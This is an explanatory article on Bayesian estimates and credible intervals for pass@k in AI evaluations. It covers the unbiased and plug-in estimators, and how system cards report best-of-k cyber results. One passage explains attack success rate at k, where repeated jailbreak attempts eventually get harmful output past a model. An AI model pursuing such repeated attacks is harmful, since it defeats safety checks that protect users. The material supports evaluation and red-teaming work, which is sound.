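# Bayesian estimates of the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and how to report them for AI models

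## What does pass@k measure, and what is uncertain about it?

Pass@k is the chance that an AI model succeeds at a task at least once in k attempts. An attempt is one complete run of the model on the task, which a grader (usually a program, sometimes a person or another model) marks as a success or a failure. Researchers use pass@k mostly where answers are easy to check, as with code that must pass a set of tests. For a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of tasks, pass@k is the average of this chance over all the tasks.

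Pass@k depends on the model's probability of succeeding on a single attempt. Evaluators cannot observe this probability directly, so they have to estimate it from a few successes and failures. Bayesian statistics lets them do this while keeping track of how uncertain the estimate is.

### Why the same model succeeds once and fails once

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random. These probabilities depend on the tokens already drawn, so a different draw near the start can lead to a very different program or proof. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws a token other than the most likely one.

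A model's answers can vary even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 research post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that one model gave 80 different answers when prompted 1,000 times at temperature 0 with "Tell me about Richard Feynman". All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

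The cause is rounding. Computers keep only so many digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are nearly tied, the small difference can change which one the model picks. When the engineers at Thinking Machines replaced the relevant code with versions whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) also reports that changing the hardware or batch size changes a model's responses.

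Differences between attempts can grow larger with agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested twelve combinations of model, supporting software and temperature on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues to fix. It ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of a combination's ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and a gap remained even at temperature 0. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

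We can therefore give each task a per-attempt success probability, p. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) treats p as a fixed and generally unknown number, provided that the agent, its environment and the grader all stay the same. In the experiments for Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, changing only the computing resources moved the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of technical tasks such as building an operating-system kernel, by 6 percentage points. So p describes the whole set-up, and running the same agent on a smaller machine can change it.

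The value of p also varies greatly between tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports p for three short programming problems given to Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model. It was 0.9 for adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for undoing a simple scrambling of letters.

### From one attempt to k

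An evaluator runs n attempts at a task, and c of them succeed. The evaluator wants to know the chance of at least one success in k attempts, where k need not equal n. For example, k might be 100 when n is only 10.

The formula comes from looking at the opposite event. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next, all k fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. In every other case there is at least one success, so for a single task

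pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Per-attempt success probability p | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 10% | 10% | 65.1% | 99.997% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 100% (to more than 25 decimal places) |

When k times p is well below 1, pass@k is close to k times p, so ten attempts at a 1% task give almost ten times the chance of success of a single attempt. The growth then slows, because successes after the first don't count. When k equals 1/p, pass@k is a little under two thirds, as with 10 attempts at 10% or 100 attempts at 1%. Among the Codex problems, ten attempts raise pass@k to 84% for the problem with p = 0.17, but only to 5% for the one with p = 0.005. A hundred attempts raise it to 39% for the second problem.

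To calculate pass@k for a benchmark, *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to each task and then averages the results. Putting the benchmark's average p into the formula instead usually gives a figure that is far too high. Codex solved 28.8% of its benchmark with one attempt per task and 70.2% with a hundred. If every task had a p of 28.8%, a hundred attempts would have solved practically all of them. The tasks that remained unsolved had a much lower p than the average.

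### Where the metric came from, and its relatives

Pass@k grew out of program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to meet a specification. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that turned line-by-line descriptions into C++ programs. It tried combinations of candidate lines, starting with the most likely, until a program passed the available tests or a budget of B trials ran out. The "success rate at B" was the share of problems for which the system produced an accepted program within that budget. With 100 trials, the best version reached 44.7%, compared with about a quarter for the single most likely translation. Because the search was ordered and did not repeat programs, the trials did not share a single success probability p, so the formula above does not apply to them.

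Chen and colleagues credited that work and applied the metric in its now-usual setting, where a model generates each sample separately from the same prompt. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with unit tests. They found that drawing only k samples per problem and counting the problems solved gave a noisy estimate, so they drew 200 samples per problem and used an unbiased estimator for any k up to 100. They also found that the best temperature depends on k. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100, because variety among the samples helps when only one has to work.

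Repeated attempts are useful when a quick check can identify a success. A programmer with a good test suite can generate a hundred candidate programs and keep one that passes. An attacker can also keep trying until a harmful request works. Kazdan and colleagues point out that a single attempt to talk a model into harmful behaviour often fails, but that the success rate can climb towards 100% with repetition, and that some deployed systems handle billions of interactions a day. A harmful request that gets through 1% of the time has a 63% chance of getting through at least once in a hundred tries. When "success" means a harmful output, pass@k is called attack success rate at k, or ASR@k.

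Pass@k is easy to confuse with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, which for one task is p^k. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* with customer service in mind, where every customer needs the right result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Its pass@3 is 98%, but all three attempts succeed only 42% of the time. The gap was also wide for one coding agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, which had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%.

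In best-of-n selection, a reward model (a second model trained to score outputs) picks one of n outputs, and only that one counts. Pass@k assumes that a correct output is always picked if there is one. Chen and colleagues measured how much this assumption can raise the score, using a simpler selection method than a reward model. With 100 samples per problem from an improved Codex, 77.5% of problems had at least one sample that passed the tests. When the researchers instead picked the sample with the highest average log-probability under the model, it passed on 44.5% of problems.

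### Luck, and ignorance of p

Even if an evaluator knew that p was exactly 10%, they could not be sure that the next ten attempts would include a success. The chance would be 65%, and further testing would not improve that forecast. Pass@k already accounts for this kind of uncertainty because it is itself a probability.

In practice the evaluator does not know p, and so does not know pass@k either. This uncertainty shrinks with more attempts. Milletarì and Kundu distinguish it from variation between runs and from differences between tasks, which would remain even if the evaluator knew every task's p exactly.

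As a running example, suppose a team runs a model on one task ten times and it succeeds once, so n = 10 and c = 1. The obvious estimate of p is 10%, but some other values fit the data nearly as well. The probability of exactly one success in ten attempts is 39% if p is 10%, 32% if p is 5%, and 27% if p is 20%. It falls to 1% if p is 50%. The probability of the observed result, viewed as a function of p, is called the likelihood.

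The likelihood alone does not give the probability that p lies in a given range. Bayes's *An Essay Towards Solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances* (1763) posed the problem of finding this probability from the number of times an event has happened and failed to happen. Solving it also requires a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the evaluator believes about p before seeing the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood at each value of p, and rescaling so that the total probability is 1, gives the posterior, which describes what the evaluator should believe after seeing the data.

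The usual prior for success counts is a Beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two positive parameters, a and b. The height of the curve at p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a + b). A large a shifts the curve towards 1, a large b shifts it towards 0, and a large a + b makes it narrow. Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every value of p is equally plausible before any data are seen.

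The attraction is that updating takes no more than addition. The likelihood of c successes and n − c failures is proportional to p^c × (1 − p)^(n−c). Multiplying that by the prior only adds to the exponents, and the result is another Beta distribution:

Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + c, b + n − c).

So a and b act like counts of earlier successes and failures, to which the evaluator adds the new ones. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) score language models this way in *Don't Pass@k*. They use a flat prior by default and suggest that results from an older version of a model could supply the prior for a newer one. Their method also handles partial credit by keeping a count for each grade.

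In the running example, Beta(1, 1) becomes Beta(2, 10). This distribution peaks at the observed rate of 10%, but its mean is 2/12, or 16.7%, because it has a long tail towards higher values. The 95% credible interval runs from 2.3% to 41.3%, which means that, given the prior and the data, p has a 95% probability of being in that range and a 2.5% probability of being on either side of it. Ten successes in a hundred attempts would give the same observed rate but a much narrower interval, from about 6% to 17%.

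A confidence interval looks similar but has a different meaning. If evaluators repeated the whole experiment many times and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, at least about 95% of those intervals would contain the true p. Because the method uses no prior, it does not give the probability that p lies inside any particular computed interval. For one success in ten attempts, the standard exact method (Clopper–Pearson) gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.3% to 44.5%.

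## What does a single best-of-k figure leave out?

After one success in ten attempts, p could plausibly lie anywhere from about 2% to 41%. Evaluators often run only about ten attempts, or fewer, on hard tasks. Some then report only the share of tasks that the model solved at least once, so a task it solved once by luck counts as much as one it solves nearly every time.

### How developers and evaluators score repeated attempts

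AI developers usually publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, when they release a major model. Two of the cyber tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) count the best of several attempts. In one of them, ExploitBench, the model gets five attempts to turn each of 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into a working attack. If any attempt reaches arbitrary code execution, meaning that the model can run any code on the target, the task earns full marks. Otherwise the score is the share of 16 capabilities that the model demonstrated in at least one attempt. This partial credit can exceed the score of the best single attempt because it combines capabilities from different attempts.

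GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but a model that often failed could have done the same. Suppose a model reached code execution in 60% of its attempts at each task. It would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts at any one task, and a 66% chance of doing so on every one of the 41 tasks. The text of the card gives neither the number of successful attempts nor an interval for the score.

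In SRE-Bench, a model must work out how 262 compiled programs function without seeing their source code. An attempt succeeds only if it meets all six of a task's objectives. OpenAI ran four independent trials and counted a task as solved if any of them succeeded. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% on this pass@4 measure, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68.7%. Their pass@1 scores were 88.0% and 55.9%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

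If p had been 55.9% on every task, Sol would have solved 96% of them in four attempts. It solved fewer, so p must have been very low on many of the unsolved tasks, as with Codex. Readers could not have inferred this from the pass@4 score alone.

The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI reports that Astra solved nine of the ten long hacking tasks in CyScenarioBench "at least once", and Sol solved six. The card does not state how many attempts these counts are based on, so the k in these best-of-k figures is unknown. It does give Astra's average success rate, 59%, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives 27% for Sol. If those averages weight all ten tasks equally, Astra succeeded in about 66% of its attempts at the nine tasks it solved, and Sol in about 45% of its attempts at its six, so Astra was also more consistent on the tasks it solved.

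Irregular's shorter "Atomic" challenges had a similar gap. Astra solved 20 of 22 at least once. Its average success rate was 100% in two of the three skills OpenAI lists, but only 52% in evasion (avoiding detection).

For attacks on the model itself, OpenAI reports a curve of the pass rate against the number of attempts. Automated attackers adapt their requests over several turns, and the model passes at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The pass rate at n attempts is therefore one minus the attack success rate at n attempts. The same card gives 95% confidence intervals for a separate test that uses a fixed set of adversarial prompts.

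Some tests of autonomous research have no natural dividing line between success and failure. In the NanoGPT test, an agent with one graphics processor tries to speed up the training of a small language model, and its score is the fraction of training time it saves. Pass@k would apply only if the evaluators chose a threshold for success. In another OpenAI test, models try to find 41 real bugs in the company's own experiments. Astra scored 78.05%, which matches 32 bugs out of 41, but the text does not give the number of attempts it had at each bug.

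Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test that gives no credit for retries. According to *Section 3*, a set of notes on the card's cyber chapter, the model scored 100% pass@1 on the 35 challenges Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public collection of 40 hacking challenges. That result is stronger than 100% pass@5 because every counted attempt had to succeed.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved its hardest range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*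 (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's success rate is 11 out of 11 if the stopped run is left out and 11 out of 12 if it is counted as a failure, but its best-of-12 score would be the same either way.

Counts like these let readers make their own calculations. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives AISI's results on an easier range called The Last Ones. A newer version of Claude Mythos solved it in 6 of 10 attempts, and an earlier version and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each solved it in 3 of 10. All three would score 100% on best-of-10. The counts are also weak evidence that the newer Mythos was better, because if both versions had a p of 45%, a gap of three or more successes would appear about one time in four.

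The token budget for each attempt matters too. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit. A "3 in 10" result therefore applies to that budget, and a larger one would probably raise p.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.35% of tasks at least once, but its pass@1 was 51.70%, and it succeeded in all 20 attempts on only 10.93% of tasks. A reader who saw only the first figure could easily think the model was dependable.

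### Three estimates from the same attempts

An evaluator who has run n attempts can calculate pass@k, for any k no larger than n, in several ways. The crudest is the observed best-of-k, which takes k of the attempts and records 1 if any succeeded and 0 if none did. In the running example of one success in ten attempts, suppose the seventh attempt succeeded. For k = 5, the first five attempts give 0 and the last five give 1, so the result depends on the order of the attempts, which carries no information about p.

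The plug-in estimate uses all ten attempts, substituting the observed rate c/n for p in the formula for pass@k. With a rate of 10% and k = 5, it gives 1 − 0.9^5, or about 0.41.

The unbiased estimator also uses all ten attempts, but it averages the observed best-of-5 over every possible choice of five. The single success is in 126 of the 252 possible choices, so the estimate is 0.50.

The general formula comes from counting the choices that contain no success. Of the n attempts, n − c failed, so C(n − c, k) of the possible sets of k consist entirely of failures. There are C(n, k) sets altogether. The share with at least one success is therefore

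1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

If there are fewer than k failures, every set must include a success, and the estimate is 1.

This estimator is unbiased because any set of k attempts chosen before looking at the results consists of k independent attempts, so its chance of containing a success is exactly pass@k. The sets overlap, but the expected value of an average doesn't depend on whether its parts are independent. So if an evaluator repeated the whole experiment many times, the estimates would average out to the true pass@k.

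### Why the plug-in estimate is too low on average

The observed rate c/n is an unbiased estimate of p, but converting it to pass@k introduces bias because the graph of pass@k against p is concave. The graph rises steeply at first and then flattens out, and its second derivative, −k(k − 1)(1 − p)^(k−2), is never positive. An observed rate that is too low therefore lowers the pass@k estimate by more than an equally large overestimate raises it.

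Suppose p is 10%, and an evaluator observes a rate of 0% half the time and 20% the other half. The observed rate is right on average, but the plug-in estimates of pass@10 are 0% and 89%, which average 45%, and the true value is 65%. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, under which the average output of a concave function cannot exceed its output at the average input.

With real binomial counts, the bias is smaller but still large. If p is 10% and n is 10, the plug-in estimate of pass@5 averages 35%, while the true value is 41%. For pass@10, it averages 49%, while the true value is 65%. Milletarì and Kundu give the corresponding argument for pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. The graph of pass^k bends the other way, so the plug-in estimate is too high on average.

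The plug-in method is equivalent to drawing k results from the observed ones *with replacement*, so the same attempt can be drawn more than once. In the running example, five draws might include the same failure three times. Repeats leave fewer distinct attempts in the draw and make it more likely to miss the success, which is why the plug-in estimate is 0.41 and the unbiased estimate is 0.50.

An unbiased method can still be far off in a single experiment, because bias is the average error over many repetitions. In the running example, the unbiased estimate of 0.50 is not necessarily closer to the truth than the plug-in estimate of 0.41, which is correct if p is 10%.

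### One success in ten and nine in ten

In the running example at k = 10, the plug-in estimate is 0.65. The unbiased estimate is 1.00, because the only way to choose ten attempts from ten includes the success. Whenever k equals n, the unbiased estimator is the same as the observed best-of-k and can only be 0 or 1. If the true pass@10 is 65%, the estimate will be 1 for 65% of experiments and 0 for the other 35%. These estimates average to the correct value, but each one is off by at least 0.35.

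Now suppose another model succeeds in nine attempts out of ten. Its unbiased pass@10 is also 1.00, even though it failed only once and the first model failed nine times.

If the observed rates are accurate, a user would need ten attempts on average to get a success from the weaker model and 1.1 from the stronger one. If each attempt takes 12 hours, that is 120 hours against about 13. The posterior for p would also be centred near the bottom of the range for the weaker model and near the top for the stronger one.

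Milletarì and Kundu found something similar in practice when they compared Qwen3.8-27B with a version that had received further reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. On the test that Li and colleagues had built, the extra training raised the average success rate in all five business areas, for example from 47.9% to 62.4% in banking support and from 64.0% to 67.9% in retail. The overall difference was no longer statistically significant at pass@5, and the two versions were almost indistinguishable at pass@20.

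The researchers conclude that the training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve. Anyone who looked only at pass@20 would have thought the training achieved very little.

### How much the unbiased estimate varies

The usual measure of an estimate's noise is its standard error, the square root of its variance. This is roughly how far the estimate typically strays from its average when the experiment is repeated. Milletarì and Kundu derive an exact formula for the variance of the unbiased estimator from the way the sets of k attempts overlap.

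Choose two sets of k attempts at random from the n. Suppose they have r attempts in common. Together they contain 2k − r different attempts, so the chance that both consist entirely of failures is (1 − p)^(2k−r). If the sets had nothing in common, that chance would be (1 − p)^(2k). The difference between the two is the covariance that the shared attempts create. The variance is the average of this difference over all the possible overlaps:

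variance = Σ w(r) × [(1 − p)^(2k−r) − (1 − p)^(2k)], summed over r from 1 to k,

where w(r) = C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k) is the probability that two random sets share exactly r attempts. When k = 1, the formula reduces to the familiar p(1 − p)/n.

Because p is unknown, evaluators put the observed rate c/n into the formula. In the running example, this gives a standard error of 33 percentage points for k = 5 and 48 points for k = 10. The model with nine successes has a standard error of about 0.001 points at k = 10. Reporting standard errors would therefore distinguish the two models that both score 100%, but it would not give a sensible range for the weaker one, because 100% plus or minus 48 points extends well above 100%.

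This method breaks down when every attempt fails (c = 0) or every attempt succeeds (c = n). The observed rate is then 0 or 1, so the two powers in the brackets are equal and every term of the sum is zero. The estimated standard error is therefore also zero, but Milletarì and Kundu warn that this does not establish that p is exactly 0 or 1.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs give an estimated pass@1 of 100% with a standard error of zero, but a model with a p of 90% would produce the same record 28% of the time. A model with a p of 5% has a true pass@10 of 40% and a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row. After ten failures, the formula would estimate its pass@10 at 0%, again with a standard error of zero. This is a serious weakness in safety testing, because hard and dangerous tasks often produce records with no successes.

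### How many attempts are enough?

The unbiased estimator exists only when n is at least k, and n should preferably be much larger. Milletarì and Kundu note that the plug-in and unbiased estimates nearly agree when n is much larger than k, but they do not set a minimum ratio. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem, twice the largest k they reported.

The table shows the effect of extra attempts at a single task where p is 10% and the true pass@10 is 65.1%. The figures come from the binomial distribution and the variance formula above.

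| Attempts run (n) | Average plug-in estimate of pass@10 | Standard error of the unbiased estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49.4% | 48 points |
| 20 | 56.8% | 29 points |
| 50 | 61.7% | 17 points |
| 100 | 63.4% | 12 points |
| 200 | 64.3% | 8 points |

Going from ten attempts to twenty cuts the plug-in's bias by almost half and the unbiased estimator's standard error by more than a third. After that, the standard error falls slowly. With 100 attempts, ten times k, it is still 12 points, while the bias is under 2. Once n is large, doubling it roughly halves the bias but reduces the standard error by only about 30%. An evaluator who needs a precise figure for one task may therefore need far more attempts than one who only wants to avoid bias.

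The uncertainty in a benchmark's average score also depends on whether the evaluator is interested in those particular tasks or in a wider population of similar ones. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each, and the average success rate was 48%. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, while treating the 20 tasks as a random sample from a wider population gave 7.3 points. More attempts at the same tasks would keep shrinking the first figure toward zero, but the second would level off because the 20 tasks would still be only a sample of that population.

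### What the point estimates do well

Lack of bias is an advantage on a large benchmark. Suppose there are 100 tasks, each with a p of 10% and ten attempts. The unbiased estimate of pass@5 for any one task has a standard error of 33 points, but the errors largely cancel in the average, which has a standard error of only 3.3 points around the true value of 41%. The plug-in estimates average about 35%, and adding tasks would not correct this bias. For a benchmark with hundreds of tasks and n well above k, the unbiased estimator gives a good overall score with very little calculation.

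It also needs no prior, so two evaluators who disagree about how capable a model is will still compute the same figure from the same counts. This is useful for a public leaderboard, where developers have an interest in the result and could dispute any prior.

Best-of-k also suits questions about whether a model can do something at all. One genuine success proves that p is above zero, however many failures came before it. In an expert-led test that OpenAI describes, GPT-6 Astra had to find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and exploit them without human guidance. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours it had adapted the attack to the official release. That success showed that the model could break into the browser, and further attempts could only have shown how often it would do so.

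## How does uncertainty about one attempt become uncertainty about k attempts?

In the running example, one success in ten attempts and a flat prior gave the posterior Beta(2, 10) for p. Each value of p determines a value of pass@k, so the evaluator can convert the posterior for p into one for pass@k without running the model again. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), which argues against bell-curve error bars for small evaluations, notes that a posterior for one question easily gives error bars for the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Error bars for a whole benchmark require a larger statistical model that links the questions.

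### The mean and the variance

The posterior is Beta(α, β), where α = a + c and β = b + n − c. The area under the curve p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1) is the beta function B(α, β), so dividing the curve by B(α, β) makes the total probability 1.

Since pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, finding its mean only requires the average of (1 − p)^k over the posterior. Multiplying the curve by (1 − p)^k adds k to the second exponent, which changes the area from B(α, β) to B(α, β + k). Therefore

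posterior mean of pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β).

When α and β are whole numbers, B(α, β) equals (α − 1)! × (β − 1)! / (α + β − 1)!. In the running example, the ratio simplifies to 110 / ((10 + k)(11 + k)). At k = 10 it is 110/420, or 0.26, so the posterior mean of pass@10 is 0.74.

The variance needs only one more ratio. Squaring (1 − p)^k gives (1 − p)^(2k), whose average comes from the same formula with 2k in place of k:

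variance of pass@k = B(α, β + 2k) / B(α, β) − [B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)]².

At k = 10 this is 110/930 − (110/420)², or 0.050, and its square root gives a standard deviation of 0.22.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the same ratio in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* for the chance that all N attempts to extract a harmful output fail. Their Beta distribution describes how p varies across harmful requests, but the algebra is identical. They show that for large N this chance shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). In the running example α is 2, so doubling a large k cuts the average chance that every attempt fails to about a quarter. If p were known, the chance would fall much faster, because each extra attempt would multiply it by the same factor, 1 − p.

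### Which summaries carry over from p

For any fixed k, pass@k rises whenever p rises. So if p has a 2.5% probability of being below 0.023, pass@10 has a 2.5% probability of being below 1 − (1 − 0.023)^10, which is 0.21. Applying the same formula to both endpoints of the 95% interval for p gives the 95% interval for pass@k. The interval for p runs from 0.023 to 0.413, so the interval for pass@10 runs from 0.21 to 0.995. The median converts the same way, from 0.148 for p to 0.80 for pass@10.

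This rule applies to equal-tailed intervals, which leave the same posterior probability below and above the interval. The main alternative is the highest-density interval, which contains the values where the posterior density is highest. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) notes that equal-tailed intervals are typically easier to compute, and that the two coincide when the posterior is symmetric with a single peak. The posterior for pass@k is usually far from symmetric, so the two intervals usually differ.

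To see its shape, call the value of pass@k y. The matching p is 1 − (1 − y)^(1/k). Substituting this into the Beta curve, and multiplying by the rate at which p changes with y, gives

density at y = [1 − (1 − y)^(1/k)]^(α−1) × (1 − y)^(β/k − 1) / (k × B(α, β)).

The extra factor is needed because intervals of equal width in p become intervals of unequal width in pass@k. In the running example, values of p from 37% to 100% all give a pass@10 between 99% and 100%.

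With k = 10 the density simplifies to 11 × [1 − (1 − y)^0.1], which rises from 0 at y = 0 to 11 at y = 1. The density for pass@10 therefore peaks at 100%, even though the most plausible single value of p, 10%, corresponds to a pass@10 of 65%. Highest-density intervals don't convert directly either. The 95% interval for p runs from 0.6% to 36.8%, and converting its endpoints gives 6% to 99%, but the 95% highest-density interval for pass@10 is 29% to 100%.

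### The posterior for one success in ten

The table gives the full result for the running example, using the flat prior.

| k | Mean of pass@k | Median | Standard deviation | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 14.8% | 10 points | 2.3% to 41.3% |
| 5 | 54.2% | 55.1% | 23 points | 10.9% to 93.0% |
| 10 | 73.8% | 79.8% | 22 points | 20.6% to 99.5% |
| 50 | 97.0% | 99.97% | 9 points | 68.5% to nearly 100% |
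| 100 | 99.1% | nearly 100% | 5 points | 90.1% to nearly 100% |

The unbiased estimate of pass@10 was 100% both for this model and for the one that succeeded in nine of its ten attempts, but their posteriors are very different. With nine successes, the posterior for p is Beta(10, 2). The 95% interval for pass@10 then runs from 99.99% to practically 100%, while the weaker model's interval starts at 21%.

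As k grows, the interval widens and then narrows. Going from one attempt to two nearly doubles the lower endpoint and raises the upper one from 41% to 66%. The interval is widest at k = 6, where it spans 83 percentage points. By then the upper endpoint is 96% and has little room to rise, so further attempts mainly raise the lower endpoint.

The interval at k = 100 is narrow because most values of p between 2.3% and 41.3% lead to nearly the same pass@100. The evaluator has not learned anything more about p. The chance that all k attempts fail is harder to estimate at large k, in relative terms. At k = 50, its 95% interval runs from about three in a trillion to 32%.

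The average chance of failing fifty times in a row depends mostly on low values of p. The posterior probability that p is below 5% is only 10%, but those values contribute 82% of that average. With so few successes, the choice of prior strongly influences that part of the distribution.

### Why the average does not carry over

The posterior mean of p is 1/6, or 16.7%. Putting it into the pass@k formula gives 1 − (5/6)^10, or 84%, which is ten points above the correct posterior mean of 74%.

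The cause is again Jensen's inequality. Suppose p were equally likely to be 1/12 or 1/4, which average 1/6. Pass@10 would then be either 58% or 94%, averaging 76%. The full posterior includes values of p more extreme than these two, so the average pass@10 is lower still.

For small k, the gap is roughly half the posterior variance of p multiplied by k(k − 1)(1 − p)^(k−2), with p set to its mean. This gives 11 points at k = 10. The gap shrinks as data accumulate because the posterior variance falls. After ten successes in a hundred attempts, the posterior is Beta(11, 91), and putting its mean into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 68% for pass@10, compared with a correct posterior mean of 66%.

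At k = 50 the two figures, 99.99% and 97.0%, are only about 3 percentage points apart, but the chance that all fifty attempts fail is about 1 in 9,100 under the first and 1 in 33 under the second. That difference would matter to someone relying on repeated attempts to complete a task.

This error is easy to confuse with the bias of the plug-in estimate, which goes in the other direction. The plug-in estimate is too low on average over repeated experiments with a fixed p. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) notes the same downward bias for a related metric, the average of pass@1 through pass@k. In the Bayesian calculation, the data are fixed and p is uncertain, so the average of pass@k is lower than pass@k at the average p.

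In the running example at k = 10, the posterior mean of the chance of at least one success is 74%. The plug-in estimate is lower, at 65%, and the estimate calculated from the posterior mean of p is higher, at 84%.

### The chance that the next k attempts include a success

The posterior mean of pass@k is also the predictive probability that the next k attempts include at least one success. If p were known, this probability would be pass@k. Since p is unknown, the evaluator averages pass@k over the posterior distribution of p, and that average is the posterior mean. A team planning ten more attempts in the running example should therefore put the chance of at least one success at 74%.

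A team that knew p was 12.5% would also give a 74% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. For fifty attempts, that team would give 99.9%, while the team with the uncertain p would give 97.0%. A single predictive probability combines luck with uncertainty about p. In the running example at k = 10, uncertainty about p accounts for about a quarter of the variance in whether a success appears, so more testing could remove at most that quarter.

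Another way to reach the same answer is to update after each attempt. In the running example the chance that the next attempt fails is 10/12. If it does, the posterior becomes Beta(2, 11) and the chance of another failure rises to 11/13. After nine straight failures it is 19/21. Multiplying all ten fractions gives 110/420, the same 26% as before. In general,

chance that the next k attempts all fail = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1).

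*Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) proves this product formula for the prior Beta(½, ½), and the same steps work for any Beta prior.

The fractions change even though the attempts are independent *given p*. A failure doesn't change p, but it is evidence that p is low, so an evaluator who doesn't know p should lower their forecast. In the running example, a success on the next attempt would raise the forecast for the one after it from 17% to 23%, and a failure would lower it to 15%. The correlation between any two future attempts is 1/(α + β + 1), which here is 1/13, or about 0.08.

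This small correlation makes unusually good and bad runs more likely. The expected number of successes in the next ten attempts is 1.67, the same as if p were known to be 1/6, but the standard deviation is 1.5 instead of 1.2, and the chance of no success is 26% instead of 16%. The number of successes follows a beta-binomial distribution.

Averaging over p accounts only for uncertainty about p. It does not correct a wrong formula for k attempts, and the formula can be wrong if someone assumes that one long attempt is equivalent to several short ones. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026) tested this assumption in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* on 57 olympiad-style mathematics problems. They used the success rate of short runs, each with a budget of 200,000 tokens, to predict how many of 171 longer runs would succeed as their budgets grew to eight times that size.

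For Claude Opus 4.8, treating each extra 200,000 tokens as a fresh attempt gave a typical error of 7.16 solved runs. Adding a Beta prior for p left the error almost unchanged, at 7.20. The error fell to 2.87 when the researchers modelled finding a strategy and completing the proof as separate steps, because a long run can build on its earlier progress.

### The same effect in forecasts of yearly risk

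Forecasters do the same calculation when they extend a yearly risk over many years. The forum post *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* starts with a 5% chance of nuclear war per year. If that rate is certain and the years are independent, the chance of avoiding war for a century is 0.95^100, or 0.6%. If the rate is uncertain and the yearly chance of war only starts at 5%, the chance of avoiding war for a century is 17%. With inputs that the post describes as more realistic, the chance of war within a century is 76% if the rate is certain and 57% if it is not.

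The reason is that a long peace would be evidence of a low rate. For example, a Beta(1, 19) distribution for the yearly risk of war has a mean of 1 in 20 and gives a 16% chance of a century without war, close to the post's figure. After forty years of peace, the mean would fall to 1 in 60.

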